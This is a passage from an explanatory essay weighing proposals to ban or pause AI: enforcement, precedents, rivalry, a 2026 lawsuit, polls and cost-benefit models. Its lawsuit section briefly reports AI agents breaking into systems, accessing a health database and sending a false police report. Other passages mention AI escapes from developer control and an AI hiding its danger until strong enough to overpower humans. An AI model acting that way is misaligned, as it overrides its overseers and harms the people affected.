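These copies affect each demand differently. A ban on particular uses can cover open-weight models like any others, because the user is the one who breaks the law. A moratorium would leave the copies in circulation, so the danger from misuse would never fall below what they already allow, and every month of delay before the halt would raise that level. A permanent ban on superhuman AI could also leave them in circulation, but people could use them as a starting point for building it. The law would have to count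 earlier training as well as new training. Otherwise, someone could download a model that had taken 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, add 9 × 10²³ more and still be under a limit of 10²⁴.

Abolishing AI requires finding the files that store existing models' weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. Running the model quickly is harder to hide, because holding the weights in memory takes about 13 H100 chips. But OpenAI designed its open-weight gpt-oss-120B to run on a single H100, and weaker models run on laptops.

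The United States has tried to contain software before. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting messages, when American export law treated strong encryption as a weapon. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. By then his supporters had printed the program as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and people in Europe scanned it back into a computer. The government largely gave up the export controls in 2000.

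### The surveillance a total ban would need

Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. A total ban could not allow this, because eight are enough to train a language model. In July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent $672 to recreate the largest version of GPT-2, the company's best language model of 2019, in 24 hours on one rented machine with eight H100s.

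Below that size, the government would have to watch ordinary computers. It could require chips that block AI calculations, but these are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, which many computer games and scientific simulations also use. It could install software that inspects what people run, but that would generate far more reports than officials could read. Because an abolitionist government could not use AI to sort the reports, it would need people to do it. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 staff in 1989 to watch 16 million citizens, or one for every 180. The same ratio in the United States would require about 1.9 million staff.

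Heinberg and Weinberg proposed nothing like this, and Weinberg objects to the surveillance that already exists. They could accept a ban that some people would evade. If governments closed the AI companies, dismantled the large data centres and outlawed the sale of AI services, most people would stop using AI, even if hobbyists kept running it on their laptops. That would eliminate most of the electricity use and probably prevent most of the effect on jobs.

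If a ban had gaps, criminals and intelligence agencies would be among those who kept using AI. Governments would have the strongest motive to exempt their own spies and armies, whose use of AI worries abolitionists most. Such a ban might therefore take AI away from tutors and translators but leave it with the police.

### Six precedents

Abolitionists usually cite early Chinese coal, Japanese guns, CFC refrigerants and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as examples of people giving up a technology. Biological weapons and human cloning are at least as relevant.

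| | Who complied | What people used instead | How cheating came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese coal, from the 12th century | No general ban existed | Charcoal, and coal in smaller amounts | Does not apply |
| Guns in Japan, 1600s to 1850s | Most lords and villages | Swords and bows, in a country at peace | Licensed gunmakers and village registers |
| CFCs, from 1987 | Nearly every country | Other chemicals | Measurements of the air |
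| Nuclear weapons, from 2017 | Only states that had none | Conventional forces | Inspections of civil nuclear material |
| Biological weapons, from 1972 | Most states, but not the Soviet Union | Nuclear and conventional weapons | A leak and defectors |
| Human cloning, from the late 1990s | Apparently everyone | Fertility treatment | No confirmed case |

The Chinese example is poor because China didn't give up coal. In the eleventh century, ironworks in the north burned large amounts of it. Robert Hartwell estimated that China made about 125,000 tons of iron in 1078, though Donald Wagner has questioned his method. The northern industry then declined amid invasions and floods. Kenneth Pomeranz adds that most of the coal lay far from the Yangzi delta, where the later economy was strongest. Officials of later dynasties closed some mines but allowed many others, and China now burns more than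 half the world's coal.

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made the Japanese case famous. Japanese armies used many guns in the late sixteenth century, and the Tokugawa shoguns who then unified the country restricted who could make and own them but didn't abolish them. The historian David Howell has shown that farmers kept many guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. The restrictions lasted because one government controlled the country and had no foreign enemy nearby. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers rushed to buy and build modern weapons. A world with several competing AI powers looks more like Japan after 1853.

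CFCs are the best precedent for a ban that worked. These chemicals cooled refrigerators and damaged the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased them out on a schedule, with temporary exemptions for uses such as asthma inhalers. Rich countries paid poorer ones to switch, and members restricted trade with non-members. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

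AI lacks both of the conditions that made this possible. A refrigerator still keeps food cold with a different coolant, but nothing can replace the AI in a chatbot. And a distant monitoring station could not detect a small training run.

The nuclear ban treaty, which Weinberg cites as a precedent, is much weaker than the CFC ban. It received 122 votes in 2017 and had 74 members by late 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty hasn't removed any warheads. Its supporters hope that stigma will eventually influence countries outside the treaty, as it did with anti-personnel landmines, which some countries that never joined the 1997 landmine treaty also stopped using. But stigma can fail when countries feel threatened. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

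Biological weapons resemble AI more closely, since the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The 1972 convention therefore allows peaceful biological work but forbids germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. It has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. A senior scientist defected and described the weapons programme in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. A secret AI project might stay hidden as long, and AI changes much faster than biological weapons do.

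Human cloning is a more encouraging precedent for abolitionists. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 after 277 attempts, and dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban, yet nobody is known to have produced a cloned baby. Scientists thought human cloning was dangerous, the public found it repugnant, and hardly anyone needed it. A similar consensus against editing the genes of future children held until 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

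Successful bans seem to depend on either a good substitute or weak demand. Today's AI has more than a billion users, and for many of its tasks the only substitute is a person's time. A ban on superintelligence fits this pattern better because nobody relies on it yet, although companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of building more powerful AI.

### International rivalry

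*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that President Trump has favoured rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China and has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves. The argument behind this policy is that a country that stops will be no safer, because its rival will build the same systems, and will lose its influence over how the world uses them.

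To see when this is right, suppose two governments each value survival at 100 and being the only one with superintelligence at 10. The chance that everyone dies is 20% if both race to build it and 15% if only one continues.

A government can sensibly race without a treaty and still obey one if it exists. Suppose it counts each percentage point of extinction risk as a loss of 1, a rival's lead as a loss of 10, and its own lead as a gain of 10. If it quits alone, it cuts the risk by 5 points but gives its rival a lead, for a net loss of 5. So it keeps racing, even though it thinks the race might well kill everyone. If both governments have stopped under an agreement, cheating would gain it a lead but create a 15% risk of extinction, also a net loss of 5, so it complies.

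The result depends on what governments believe. If a government thinks it would run a 5% risk by building superintelligence alone, it expects to lose 5 and gain 10 by cheating, so it will cheat unless inspectors are likely to catch it and the penalties are high.

Rivalry between countries is a far stronger argument against abolishing all AI than against a joint ban on the most dangerous kind. A country that secretly kept narrow AI for its factories, weather forecasts or drones would get the benefit without any risk of extinction, so every government would have a reason to cheat, whatever it believed about superintelligence.

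Abolitionists can answer that a country benefits from giving up a harmful technology, even if its rivals keep it. This is true of some products. If AI companions make people lonelier, a country could ban them without losing any advantage to China. But the argument fails for weapons, since an army fighting in Ukraine without self-guiding drones would be at a disadvantage against one that had them.

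Another reply is that rivals already agree on some limits. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side wanted to hand over that decision, so they gave up very little by agreeing.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

Campaigners have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* describes the July break-in at Hugging Face and later incidents in which agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also cites the companies' own warnings against them. Anthropic, for example, had just told investors that the whole insurance industry might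 be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits name five, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement;
- developing AGI or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
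- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as public health.

In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to forbid the companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of 12 November, and to forbid AI from autonomously running research into more capable AI. This would freeze frontier development but leave existing models in use, which is far short of abolition.

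Private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. That may be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy.

The order itself will be harder to win. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but thinks the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of a system as if it meant an inability to control it. Regulators allow aircraft and medicines even though nobody can predict perfectly how they will perform. The judge would also face the definition problem again, because somebody would have to decide whether a new model that was better at mathematics than last year's but worse at hacking was "more capable". And the order would bind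 only the defendants, so Chinese developers of open-weight models would be free to catch up and then overtake them.

The federal government might oppose such an order too. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a suit over gas turbines at a data centre belonging to Musk's xAI, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security. Public Citizen, one of the nonprofits in the November case, calls that claim vague.

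No court had ruled on the nonprofits' case by the day after they filed it. Florida has separately asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). A judge may find these narrower requests easier to grant. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that other plaintiffs accuse AI companies of breaking antitrust law by agreeing to slow down. A court order or a statute would protect the companies from that charge better than a private agreement would.

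### Data centres and union contracts

Data centres are an attractive target because they are large and visible and need permits. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, stopped accepting data centre applications for a year. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres until the country has safeguards for safety, jobs and the environment. Congress has not passed it, though Swenson notes that the Democrats who won control in the midterm elections stress the need to regulate AI.

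Some countries have already restricted new data centres because of the land and electricity they use. The Netherlands stopped issuing permits for the largest ones for nine months in 2022 and afterwards confined them to a few places. Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, and many developers built just across the border in the Malaysian state of Johor instead. This supports Bregman's complaint that local bans move data centres elsewhere, though a national ban would at least prevent developers from moving to another state within the same country.

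Even a perfectly enforced ban on building data centres would leave existing ones running, and their owners could keep replacing old chips with faster ones. The ban would slow the growth of AI but would not limit what a model may do. It would also delay data centres meant for email and banking unless officials could tell in advance which ones were for AI.

Unions have had more success, on a smaller scale. The contract that American dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts ratified in February 2025 keeps fully automated equipment out of their ports until 2030. Politico's journalists had a contract that required notice and human oversight when the company introduced AI, and in late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken it. Such agreements are easy to enforce because the people they protect are present when someone breaks them. They are the nearest thing to McQuillan's refusal that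 has legal force, but they restrict only an employer's use of a technology and have no effect on its development.

### Public opinion

Polls show widespread worry about AI, but the results depend on the question. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Half said they were "more concerned than excited", 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

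Support for bans on superhuman AI is also high. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British adults favoured prohibiting "smarter-than-human" AI. In an American survey for the Future of Life Institute that autumn, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. That figure combines supporters of a permanent ban with supporters of a moratorium. Both organisations campaign for restrictions, so they had reason to publicise high numbers.

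Wording can shift poll results by several points. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities found 51% of Americans in favour of a pause on AI research, while YouGov found 58–61% support using other questions about a pause. None of these polls asked about abolishing all AI, and people who would ban superintelligence may feel differently about banning the chatbots they already use.

A ban would need strong political support. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne suggested that people who want a ban might do better to use AI accidents to build that support than to prevent them, because people would grow complacent without accidents. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, reject this plan because they doubt it is permissible to let people come to serious harm for an uncertain future benefit. Companies could also dismiss a small accident as a glitch, and a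 huge one might come too late. There might be no warning at all if a dangerous AI behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower humans.

Sterri and Skjelbred propose to use unemployment instead. If AI destroyed jobs quickly and in many countries at once, workers would see a common threat, and unions could demand a global ban on frontier research. Slow losses would not have this effect, because governments could buy off discontented workers, and those who lost their jobs might blame themselves for failing to retrain. They therefore conclude that campaigners may, in the short run, have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

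Sterri and Skjelbred admit that this plan is "ethically dubious", but argue that society already allows firms to replace workers with machines because automation has made nearly everyone richer in the long run. That defence is weak because a firm that automates is trying to make something more cheaply, whereas these campaigners would want the workers to suffer. The plan would also divide the movement into people who speed up job losses and people who befriend the unions, and Sterri and Skjelbred concede that it might collapse if the public found out.

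Mass unemployment could also make the world more dangerous. It might bring authoritarian governments to power, raise tensions between countries and increase the number of skilled, angry people willing to misuse AI. Each of these would make a treaty less likely or more urgent. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a milder policy of slowing automation would probably fail. If it succeeded, they argue, investors would keep funding research until the ban on use gave way, and far more powerful systems would then arrive all at once.

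Events in 2026 fit the accident theory better than the unemployment theory. AI has probably cut entry-level hiring in some American offices, but slowly, and no international labour movement against frontier research has followed. The July break-in did little damage, and nobody had to allow it on purpose, but within four months it had helped bring about Amodei's change of mind, the nonprofits' lawsuit and pauses at OpenAI.

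Workers might also want something different from what the philosophers want for them. A ban on frontier research would leave today's models in use, so a union acting in its members' interest would first demand limits on how employers use AI. The dockworkers' contract set such limits, and the protection it gave them did not depend on stopping research elsewhere.

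## What stopping would cost

Even an enforceable ban would be a mistake if people lost more from it than they gained. The case against stopping rests partly on the benefits AI has already brought, but mostly on those its supporters expect.

### Benefits achieved and benefits promised

Some of the best medical evidence comes from breast screening. Kristina Lång and colleagues at Lund University randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI software that helped the radiologists. They reported in 2025 that screening with AI found 29% more cancers and cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44%. In January 2026 they reported that about 12% fewer cancers had appeared between screenings in the AI group, though chance could explain the difference. The trial hasn't shown that fewer women will die, and some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone.

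AI has also helped a man with motor neurone disease to talk. In June 2025 Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, described a brain implant that turned his attempts at speech into a synthetic voice almost instantly. Listeners understood nearly 60% of his words, compared with 4% when he spoke unaided. He is only one patient, but his case is a good reply to Weinberg, who discusses brain implants only as a way for corporations to control people.

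That same summer, India's agriculture ministry sent AI monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers, who can lose their seed if they plant too early. This shows how cheaply AI can reach people on low incomes, without showing how much the farmers earned as a result.

The scans, the implant and the forecasts all use narrow AI. The most striking achievement of a general-purpose model is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is a great gain in knowledge, but it hasn't made anyone healthier. A moratorium on frontier training starting in 2025 would have spared the three narrow systems and probably prevented the proof, while abolition would have prevented all four.

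The promised benefits are far larger. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Delay matters to him personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Early results give this forecast some support. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug it had designed with AI for a fatal lung disease. Over 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. But the trial had only 71 patients, and most drugs that reach this stage fail later. Even if AI designed perfect drugs, patients would have to wait for trials to show that they were safe, which makes Amodei's shorter estimate hard to believe.

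### Andreessen and the accelerationists

*Accelerationists* want AI to develop faster. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published their best-known statement, the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in October 2023. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called it "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was blocked.

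According to *Marc Andreessen just dropped a 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* (Jones, 2023), Andreessen described AI as a "philosopher's stone" that could cure illnesses and stop pandemics. He scoffed at the idea that technology takes jobs or hurts the environment, and thought the world's population could easily grow to 50 billion. Heinberg, who wanted fewer people consuming less, disagreed with him on almost every point.

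Andreessen's accusation of murder assumes that the AI would have been safe if built, which is the point in dispute. He is right that blocking a rescue is worse than failing to attempt one. But drug regulators make dying patients wait for trials, and few people call them murderers, because untested medicines also kill.

Fortune (2023) responded to Andreessen by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. Five months later, Heinberg called for a ban on all AI research, which would include those fields. Andreessen's charge therefore applies more fairly to abolitionists than to people who want a moratorium on frontier models.

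Accelerationists also argue that aeroplanes and anaesthetics became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good argument for releasing most narrow AI, but not for releasing a system whose first serious failure could kill everyone.

### Bostrom's two answers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make human extinction by AI a respectable academic subject, has calculated the losses from delay in two very different ways.

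Bostrom (2003) concluded in *Astronomical Waste* that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by a single percentage point. He estimated that if humanity spread through the nearest galaxies, each second of delay in doing so would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of 10 million years would lose only about 1% of a future that lasted a billion years.

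In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a *person-affecting* view, which considers only people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, and live for 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

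(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence only extended the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%.

Waiting may still be better than launching immediately, because researchers could use the time to make AI safer. Bostrom's formula for the best wait, in years, is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400). Roughly, people should wait as long as another year of safety work saves more lives than the delay costs. The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The last column assumes that people value each future year 3% less than the year before it.

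| Risk today | Best wait | Best wait with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

These figures support a moratorium more than Bostrom's reputation as a new accelerationist suggests. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. If by disaster he means extinction, the optimal delay in Bostrom's model is more than nine years.

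This way of counting also allows a large risk. Under the model's formula, going ahead would be the best choice after the 9.4-year wait, even though the chance of killing everyone would still be nearly 19%.

Bostrom would rather developers moved quickly towards AGI and then paused for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the real system. That is plausible, but his plan relies on companies stopping when continuing would be most profitable, and on the system staying contained while researchers study it. The escapes of 2026 cast doubt on the second assumption.

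His conclusions depend heavily on very long lives. With 3% discounting and no safety progress, the tolerable risk drops from 97% to about 44%, because distant centuries then count for little. In a footnote, he allows the risk to stand for the share of people who die. On that reading, the simplest version of his model would justify killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

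In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects more broadly that Bostrom leaves out future generations and most of what living people want, such as for humanity to continue. Bostrom does say plainly that he set future generations aside and that his models don't support any particular policy. Together, the two papers show that how much harm delay does depends largely on whose lives count.

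### Ralston's specialised models

In *Stop!*, Geoff Ralston (2026), a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, asks frontier researchers to abandon work on superintelligence and AI that improves itself. He accepts that advanced AI will save lives, but he thinks specialised AI such as AlphaFold and self-driving cars can do that. He adds that people have only begun to use existing models, so using them more widely would bring plenty of benefits.

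Self-driving cars are a good example. In 2025, researchers at Waymo reported that over 56.7 million miles, the company's driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads. Waymo was studying its own product, and the exact figure is uncertain because serious crashes are rare, but such a large difference is hard to dismiss.

An accelerationist could reply that specialised models will supply only part of what people hope for. AlphaFold can't plan an experiment, run a trial or work out why a drug failed. A general-purpose agent might do all of these, but the same range of abilities would make it dangerous. If so, Ralston's plan gives up some cures. Nobody knows how many, since nobody has put as much money into specialised models alone as into general-purpose ones.

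By his argument, people would give up less under a moratorium but more under abolition, because a moratorium would preserve the benefits of narrow AI and a total ban would end them. Spreading today's chatbots more widely also requires keeping them running, which abolition would not allow. An abolitionist therefore can't answer Andreessen by pointing to AlphaFold, since a total ban would end that too.

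### Hoel's commandment

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer, doubts that anyone should decide whether to stop AI development by adding up gains and losses. He wrote *We need a Butlerian Jihad against AI* when GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was among the best models. The title comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people have destroyed their thinking machines and forbid making another "in the likeness of a human mind".

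Hoel criticizes the use of *expected value*, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a physics experiment has a one in 50 million chance of destroying the Earth. With six billion people alive, that amounts to 120 expected deaths, and no ordinary experiment could go ahead if it were certain to kill 120 people. But a defender of the experiment can imagine a one in a billion chance that it leads to faster-than-light travel and trillions of happy lives. Each side can keep inventing such outcomes, so the calculation never settles whether the experiment should go ahead.

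Hoel also imagines a coin toss that cures one sick person if it goes well and wipes out humanity if it goes badly. At odds of a few trillion to one, the expected value is positive. He thinks most people would refuse at any odds, because the bet is wrong. He cites the philosopher John Searle, who said that no odds could make it rational for a parent to bet a child's life for a quarter.

Searle's example is less convincing than it sounds, since a parent who drives a child to the shop for sweets accepts a tiny risk of death for a similarly small reward. Hoel's objection is strong against probabilities that someone invented to fill a gap in an argument, but weaker against a 10% risk, which is large enough that people would want to know what they were getting in return.

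Hoel proposes a moral rule in place of the sum. He thinks researchers trying to build a humanlike mind would first produce many deranged ones and have to destroy them, and that the finished minds would in effect be slaves. He also thinks that even if all went well, a machine that wrote better poems than any person would debase human beings by existing. He compares such machines to human-animal hybrids, which he says the international community regards as abominations.

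That precedent is weaker than he suggests. Since 2008 British law has let licensed researchers create embryos that mix human and animal material, provided they destroy them within 14 days. People who don't feel revulsion also have little reason to accept a rule based on it, and many people now talk to chatbots every day without feeling debased.

The rule has the advantage that no promised cure can outweigh it. But Hoel applies it only to "strong AI", meaning AI general enough to reason and act like a person, so he supports a permanent ban on that kind of AI rather than the abolition of all AI. He explicitly exempts self-driving cars, and would let a company build a system if it could show that the system was specialised and not conscious in the way people are.

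Some people who fear extinction have also begun to argue in terms of duty. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), Mowshowitz calls it "deontologically evil" to build something that might kill everyone, meaning wrong whatever good might come of it. This argument also doesn't apply to breast-screening software.

### A worked comparison

A simple calculation can still show where people disagree, though the figures below are invented and are not a forecast. One point is 1% of the remaining life of everyone now alive. Losing one point is as bad as a 1% chance of extinction, about 80 million deaths at an average age, or everyone losing five months of life.

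Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if development continues. A ten-year frontier moratorium cuts this to 5%, because researchers use the time well. A total ban cuts it to 4%, with the remaining risk coming from secret projects.

| | No stop | Frontier moratorium | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk avoided | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Social harm avoided | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Benefits lost | 0 | 2 | 10 |
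| Net gain | 0 | +4 | −1 |

Going from the moratorium to the total ban avoids 1 more point of catastrophe and 2 more of social harm but loses 8 more points of benefits, a net loss of 5 points. Most of the protection against extinction comes from stopping frontier development, which the moratorium already does, so fear of extinction does little to justify going further.

If the original risk were 30% instead of 10%, both kinds of stop would look better than carrying on, but the ban wouldn't improve relative to the moratorium unless it also removed much more of the risk. If the ban cut the risk to 1%, it would be better than doing nothing but still 2 points worse than the moratorium. Someone worried about what happens after the ten years could instead choose a permanent ban on superhuman AI, which would keep most of the extra safety without giving up weather forecasts.

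Suppose that 6 of the 10 points of benefit lost under the total ban come from superhuman AI and 4 from ordinary AI. A permanent ban on superhuman AI would lose the same 6 points. Abolition would also end ordinary AI, which would avoid 2 points of harm but give up 4 points of benefit. The harm avoided would equal the benefit lost if ordinary AI did twice as much harm or half as much good.

Neither change is absurd, but both are large. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If self-driving cars prevented half of those deaths for 40 years, they would save 24 million lives, or 0.3 points, so ordinary AI would need many benefits of that size to reach 4 points. Two points of harm is like taking ten months from everybody's life, and the effects that researchers have measured on jobs, the climate and public debate don't obviously add up to that.

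Heinberg would have rejected the bottom half of the table because he objected to human power itself and would have counted much of the "benefit" as harm. Under those values, the total ban is the best option, whatever the evidence shows about extinction or breast cancer.

A moratorium would be worse than carrying on if ten years of work cut the risk by less than 1 point. Amodei would object that the table treats the risk as fixed. He says that building AI isn't like rolling "grim cosmic dice", because the danger depends on how carefully people train and test it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably China's agreement. If Lifland is right, a short moratorium would cut the risk by less than the 5 points in the table, and a long one would lose more benefits.

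Assuming 1,400-year lives, as Bostrom does, can also reverse the result. If developers could launch superintelligence today at a 10% risk, people would live another 1,260 years on average. After a ten-year moratorium the risk would be 5%, but about 22% of people would have died waiting, so the average would be about 1,045 years. The moratorium would give the higher average only if launching today carried a risk above about 25%. The total ban would do worst, leaving everyone with 40 years.

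A moratorium also gives up less if superintelligence is far off. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil puts the chance of an AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. On Erdil's estimate, a pause starting now would delay fewer cures in its first years but also prevent less danger.

### Who pays, and whether development would restart

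A single total doesn't show who gains and who loses. An 80-year-old with cancer has little to lose from a rushed launch and may not survive a ten-year wait, while a healthy child can wait. Bostrom argues that a government that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner, since the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain. But the harms of ordinary AI often fall on poor people. Adding up gains and losses treats one woman's early tumour diagnosis from a scanner as compensation for a Dutch mother's lost childcare benefit, even though the diagnosis does nothing for the mother.

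Most people think a right protects someone from being harmed for the benefit of others. A court that finds a fraud-detection model discriminatory doesn't ask how many patients a different model has helped. Rights are therefore a strong reason to ban particular uses of AI, even if AI does more good than harm overall, but a poor reason to ban a medical scanner that violates nobody's rights.

Consent is a harder problem for abolitionists. Häggström thinks developers should not build superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's people agree. By the same standard, abolitionists would need to ask the billion people who use AI, and the patients who hope to use it, before stopping its development.

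Mistakes also differ in how far people can undo them. Extinction is permanent, whereas governments can repeal a ban, though repeal would not help anyone who died while it was in force. Some people doubt that governments would repeal it. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter". Bostrom adds that the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer another delay.

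Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear bizarre. She compares people who hold it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters say, people are unlikely to forget it.

Past halts to technology have included both temporary and lasting ones. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined the DNA of different species. They met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on safety rules and went back to work. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after a referendum in 1987 and has not reopened any. The biologists wanted to resume their experiments and had a clear idea of what would let them, while many of the Italian voters never wanted nuclear power back.
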